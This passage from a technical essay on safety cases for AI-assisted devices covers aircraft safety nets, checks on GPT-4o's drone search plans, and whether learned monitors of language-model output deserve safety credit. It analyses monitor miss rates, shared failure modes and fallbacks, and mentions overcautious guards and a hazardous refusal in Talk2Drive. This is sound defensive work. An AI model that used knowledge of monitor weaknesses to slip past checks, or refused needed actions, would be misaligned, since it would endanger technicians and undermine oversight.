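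*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) shows what a check can achieve when engineers know every correct output. It studies software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A very large table contains the right advice for each situation, and researchers have compressed such tables into neural networks, which make some errors. To build a safety net, engineers run the network on every entry and copy the entries it gets wrong into a smaller table. In flight, the software looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

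They built safety nets for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% and 97.77% of the entries on average, and the smaller tables corrected the rest. Computing an answer took less than 60 microseconds on average on a workstation, and the advice only has to change once a second.

The combined system is guaranteed to match the original table at every listed situation, but a real aircraft is usually between listed situations. The software then uses the advice for the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover whether that advice is right. The memory saving is also doubtful for these simplified systems. Their tables have about 2.2 million and 36 million entries, so a plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. The safety nets take 4.8 MiB and 223 MiB, although a more compact file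 format could shrink them.

Nobody can write such a table for a language model. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word strings, and even the small share that makes sense is too large to list. But some parts of the handheld have few enough cases to list. If the manual has 200 procedures, the maker can store the required warnings for all 200 and test every entry.

Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, check decisions for which there is no complete table, made by drones searching for missing people. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a mitten, GPT-4o describes it, judges its relevance and proposes where to search next. Flying there may be physically safe but waste time when the missing person needs to be found quickly.

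A separate program therefore estimates where the person could be. For each small square on the map, it multiplies a score for how easily the person could have reached it by a score for how much people tend to follow nearby features such as trails. It combines these values into a score q for each search area, then compares the proposed area with the best one:

ρ = q(proposed) / q(best)

ρ is the proposed area's score divided by the best area's score, so if they score 0.05 and 0.20, ρ is 0.25. The program accepts the proposal if both ρ and the proposed area's rank are high enough. If not, but at least one of the two reaches a lower limit, the program refers the proposal to a human. Otherwise it rejects the proposal. The limits are looser when no area on the map scores clearly higher than the others.

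For clues in the expected area, the check accepted 53% of the plans, sent 43% to a human and rejected 5%. For remote clues, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a human and rejected 44%. The check responds to distance, time and terrain, but the study does not report how many accepted plans were wrong, so it gives no miss rate.

Those results come from a version that ignored the new clue. In the other version, the program raises the probability around any clue that GPT-4o considers relevant, then uses the updated map to check GPT-4o's plan. This version accepted more plans but was less independent of GPT-4o, because if GPT-4o misjudged a clue, the map would shift towards the same mistake. GPT-4o correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant clues in the tests, but ten are too few to rule out such an error. The check took between 3 seconds and a minute on a server, far longer than the handheld's monitor is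 allowed.

For text, the nearest equivalent to a boundary is a rule about what an answer must contain and in what order. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes three layers of such checks around a language model but does not test them. The simplest looks for forbidden words, another applies rules specific to the subject area, and a third predicts whether the output is about to become unsafe. Ferrando suggests that language models could help draft rules and make predictions, but argues that enforcement "must remain formal". If a prediction is unreliable, the system should ignore it and return to ordinary checking.

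A rule for the handheld might require an instruction to test for voltage before any instruction to remove the cover. A program that applies this rule correctly can still fail, because it may not recognise both instructions in the model's wording.

The maker can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model return a step number instead of a sentence. An ordinary program can then check that the technician has confirmed the earlier steps and read out the manual's own text. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that how an AI system produced a plan does not matter if the plan passes a verified checking tool. With this design, the handheld's model would have very limited authority, like ASTREA's. It could still choose the wrong procedure, and it could no longer explain a step in its own words, an ability that may be why the customer wanted a language model.

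### An argument for the capacitor warning

Suppose the maker keeps free-form answers and writes a safety argument for one hazard, in which a technician touches a charged capacitor because the handheld gave too short a waiting time or no warning. In this design, a simple program plays the manual's warning before any answer about a procedure that exposes a capacitor, whatever the model has written. A learned monitor then checks for answers that contradict the warning.

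| Element | Content | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The handheld's answers do not lead a technician to touch a charged capacitor | The goals below |
| Context | One shipped build, one type of cabinet and a list of procedures | Hashes of the files and the approved list |
| Assumption | The manual gives the right waiting time | Confirmation from the cabinet's manufacturer |
| Warning goal | The fixed warning plays before every relevant answer | Code review and a test of every procedure on the list |
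| Monitor goal | The monitor misses at most 10% of contradictory answers and takes at most 0.2 s | Labelled errors from the shipped build and timing tests under load |
| Fallback goal | The manual's paragraph starts within 4 s of the question if no approved answer is ready | Tests with a stalled model, a crashed monitor and a busy processor |

The warning goal is the easiest to establish, because the list is short enough to test completely. By the earlier calculation, establishing the monitor goal requires a test in which the monitor catches every one of at least 30 independent hazardous errors. None of the monitor experiments measured contradictory or missing maintenance warnings, so the monitor goal would start out undeveloped, like the one in the Talk2Drive argument.

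An assessor should then try to defeat the argument. Each of these objections would succeed unless the maker had an answer to it:

| Objection | What it would defeat | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The device misheard the cabinet's number and played the wrong warning | Warning goal | The technician scans a code on the cabinet |
| The technician hears the warning so often that they ignore it | Top goal | Trials with technicians, and warnings only where the manual requires them |
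| Someone wrote the test errors on purpose | Monitor goal | Count misses on the model's own errors |
| The model repeats the same wrong time with confidence | Monitor goal | Compare times in the answer with the manual, and test repeated errors separately |
| The monitor crashes or returns an invalid score | Fallback goal | Treat a missing or invalid score as an alarm |
| Someone has fitted a capacitor that discharges more slowly | Assumption | Measure the voltage before anyone touches it |

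No check on the text could address the last objection, but a voltmeter would detect the remaining charge. If the maker connected one to the handheld, a simple program could withhold the next step until the voltage had fallen below a set limit. This would be the handheld's closest equivalent to the aircraft's boundary. The maker would need evidence that it works, including a test for a broken lead, which could make a charged capacitor appear safe.

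The checks can also provide evidence about each other. Suppose a rule that compares waiting times blocks an answer that the learned monitor had passed. If the manual is right and the rule has parsed the answer correctly, the log contains a known miss by the monitor. The depot can collect these cases without paying anyone to label every answer. They would cover only errors that the rule can detect, so they could not give the monitor's overall miss rate.

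Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a related kind of evidence, the safety performance indicator, which tracks a less critical claim to give early warning that a critical one may fail. Their example is a self-driving car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Repeated breaches of that distance show that something is wrong before the car hits anybody. The handheld could record how often a technician tries to continue before the voltage has fallen.

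### When silence or refusal is hazardous

A fallback is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. A failed train can usually stop, but a car that brakes suddenly may cause another accident. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite dozens of reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco. A car that stops whenever its software's confidence is low could avoid a collision and still delay an ambulance.

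The Talk2Drive refusal shows why one fixed response cannot cover every command. If the model refuses to change lanes, staying in the lane is often safe, but carrying on may be the worst response if it refuses to stop. A designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each situation, including on the handheld.

| Situation | Effect of silence or refusal | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The supply is off and the technician asks for background information | Lost time | Say that no answer is available |
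| The technician asks how long to wait for the capacitor | The technician may rely on memory | Read the manual's paragraph |
| The technician has removed half the fixings from a live part | The part may move or fall | Read instructions for securing it |
| A colleague has had an electric shock | Help arrives later | Play recorded emergency instructions |

The emergency instructions should not depend on the language model. A physical button could play the recorded instructions, so that neither a misheard question nor an overcautious guard can block them. The maker would still have to ensure the instructions suit the site, because the way to cut the supply differs between buildings.

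Trying again is a common fallback in other systems. RvLLM, which Ferrando describes, checks answers against expert rules and either generates a new answer or gives none. The handheld doesn't have time for a second attempt, and a fixed model may repeat the error anyway. The search drones can send a doubtful plan to a human and continue their current task while they wait, but a technician without a network connection can't consult anyone.

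Frequent false alarms can teach technicians to ignore even a harmless fallback. A safety case that relies on a fallback should therefore include a limit on how often it is likely to occur and a test of how technicians respond to it.

### Whether a learned monitor can carry safety credit

Engineers disagree about how much safety credit to give a learned monitor. Safety credit is the reduction in risk that a safety argument attributes to a component. In the capacitor argument, crediting the monitor with a miss rate of 10% means assuming that it removes nine in ten contradictory answers. If the monitor gets no credit, the other barriers have to make the device safe enough even when it removes none.

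Bloomfield and Rushby make the stronger case against giving a monitor credit in a safety argument. They classify a guard that depends on machine learning as unassured or, at best, weakly assured, because nobody understands it well enough to show that it will work on new inputs. Testing alone provides little confidence. If a component has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a one in two chance of running for another n hours without failing. If they have examined its design and are 95% confident that it has no faults, they can expect roughly another 10n hours without failure. Engineers can have that prior confidence in a short program that plays a warning, but not in a probe with 2,048 trained weights, because inspecting the weights does not explain which errors the probe will miss.

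Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each fail seriously once in a million requests. The first has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million requests, and the second has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. Testing with a billion requests would reveal nearly all of the first system's faults but only 1% of the second's. Bloomfield and Rushby expect serious failures of language models to resemble those of the second system, in which case fixing the errors found in testing would barely reduce the risk.

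Guardrails inside a language model may not fail independently of it. A hidden-state probe is a separate program, but it shares this weakness to some extent. If the model has misunderstood the question, the hidden states that the probe reads will reflect the misunderstanding.

The case for giving a learned monitor credit in a safety argument starts from the limits of conventional checks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards without machine learning can be crude, and cite tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. Text is even harder to check with handwritten rules, which may not recognise that "you can start straight away" contradicts a five-minute wait, while a learned monitor might. If the maker gives the learned monitor no credit, it has to forbid free-form answers or find another barrier for every error that rules cannot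 recognise.

Handwritten rules are also less trustworthy than their simple code makes them look. Engineers can prove that a program searches correctly for "five minutes", but they can only learn how often that search finds a dangerous instruction by testing it on real answers. In this respect, a rule about free text is more like a learned monitor than a voltmeter. If the monitor misses fewer errors than the rule in the same test, it seems inconsistent to give the rule full credit and the monitor none just because people can read the rule's code.

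Supporters of credit can also point out that not every claim needs aviation's level of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for some systems with modest targets and no immediate, frequent danger to life, although they say that typical AI benchmarks do not qualify. Feakins and colleagues say that run-time monitoring becomes more important when deployers cannot control how a supplier built the model. A measured miss rate of 10% is weak evidence that a system meets a target of one injury in a million hours, but it is evidence that the monitor removes many errors.

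Removing the learned monitor from the argument shows which claims still hold without it. For the capacitor, the fixed warning and the voltage check could support the safety claim, and the monitor would reduce the number of contradictory answers they have to deal with. The monitor would then have the same role as the limitation system in a nuclear power station. It could be imperfect without undermining the main claim, as long as its false alarms did not make technicians ignore the other barriers.

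The clinic tablet is a harder case because no measurement like a voltmeter reading can show whether a patient needs to go to hospital. Its maker could always display the referral protocol and use the model only to find the relevant page, which would leave little for a learned monitor to do. If the model gives its own advice, the safety argument has to rely on either the monitor or the nurse to catch errors. The monitor should get no more credit than its measured performance on the tablet's own errors supports. Relying on the nurse also requires evidence, because a nurse who already knew the answer might not have asked.
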